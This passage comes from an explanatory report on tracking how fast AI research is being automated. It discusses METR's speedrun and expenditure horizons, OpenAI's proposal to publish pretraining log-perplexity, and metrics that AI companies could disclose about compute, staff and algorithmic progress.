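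If agents no longer get stuck before people do, the two curves never cross. METR says AI research would count as automated by many definitions if this held across a leading company's work. People have put about $250,000 of labour into the speedrun. If expenditure horizons doubled as fast as time horizons, they would grow from $3,300 to that amount in about 22 months, but METR does not yet have a trend for expenditure horizons. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the tests left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. If newer models also get stuck after a few thousand dollars while staff report rising uplift, then uplift is a poor guide to when AI can work without people.

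The speedrun is also evidence on whether ideas are getting harder to find. The human effort needed for a 1% improvement stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Cotra's estimate of a 10x labour uplift at Anthropic assumes that each improvement takes more effort as research speeds up. METR doubts that the effort would stay constant over a wider range, and the speedrun is tiny compared with a real training run, so this is only slight evidence against her assumption.

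METR would still like to measure a person working with an agent, which is how most AI research now happens. That would require another trial in which some researchers work without AI. AI companies would also have to say whether they have trained their models on the speedrun, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed.

### Pretraining perplexity

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes that AI companies publish how well their models predict text after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity:

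log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the right token. The model that began producing OpenAI's major mathematical results scored about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%. OpenAI expects further new abilities to appear at scores of 0.68 to 0.70. It wants companies to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can monitor such models better.

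Perplexity would show forecasters which stage of training is driving a trend. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity. Between those two models, time horizons grew from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, so almost none of that 90-fold increase came from better prediction of text. It came mostly from reasoning and other later training, the kind of gain that *METR Time Horizons* predicts will slow. Perplexity has improved rapidly since GPT-5.3. If that continues, horizons could keep growing quickly even after the gains from reinforcement learning fade.

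Perplexity could also test claims about uplift, provided companies publish training compute alongside it. If AI is making researchers much more productive, the compute needed to reach a given perplexity should fall faster than before. OpenAI attributes its steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. This is some evidence against very high uplift at OpenAI so far.

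Comparing companies is harder, because they divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test text. Companies with different tokens could report the loss per byte instead, but they would still need a shared test set. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score. OpenAI expects small improvements in perplexity near that limit to correspond to large gains in ability, so a flattening curve would not necessarily mean that progress had slowed.

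### What companies would have to disclose

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research. Several would help with questions that forecasters can't currently answer:

| Metric | What it would help to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How a company divides its compute between activities | Whether extra experiments explain faster progress | Companies need a system for classifying how they use compute |
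| Compute's share of research spending | Whether chips are replacing labour | The share also rises when a company simply buys more chips |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether AI is replacing staff or hiring explains the gains | Performance is hard to compare |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result | Whether algorithms are improving faster | Companies may have to run new tests or train new models |

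The division of compute matters most for interpreting Anthropic's speed-up, because Tadepalli objects that the company may have bought far more compute for experiments. OpenAI's current data can't separate the effect of agents from the effect of compute. Experiments per active researcher reached a record there in August, but Help Net Security reports that researchers were using agents more and getting more compute at the time.

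Much of this data is commercially sensitive, and Anthropic has already redacted some of it from METR's report. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and publish totals for the industry. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Securities rules may also limit what Anthropic discloses, since thezvi notes that they restrict what it can say until December 14, following its stock market listing.

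For most of these measures, forecasters mainly need growth rates, so a company could keep the absolute numbers secret by setting the value for January 2026 to 100 and publishing only the changes. Uplift is an exception, because a forecaster has to subtract 1 before calculating a doubling time. An index that rises from 100 to 165 could mean that uplift went from 2x to 3.3x, with a doubling time of five months, or from 1.2x to about 2x, with a doubling time of less than three months.
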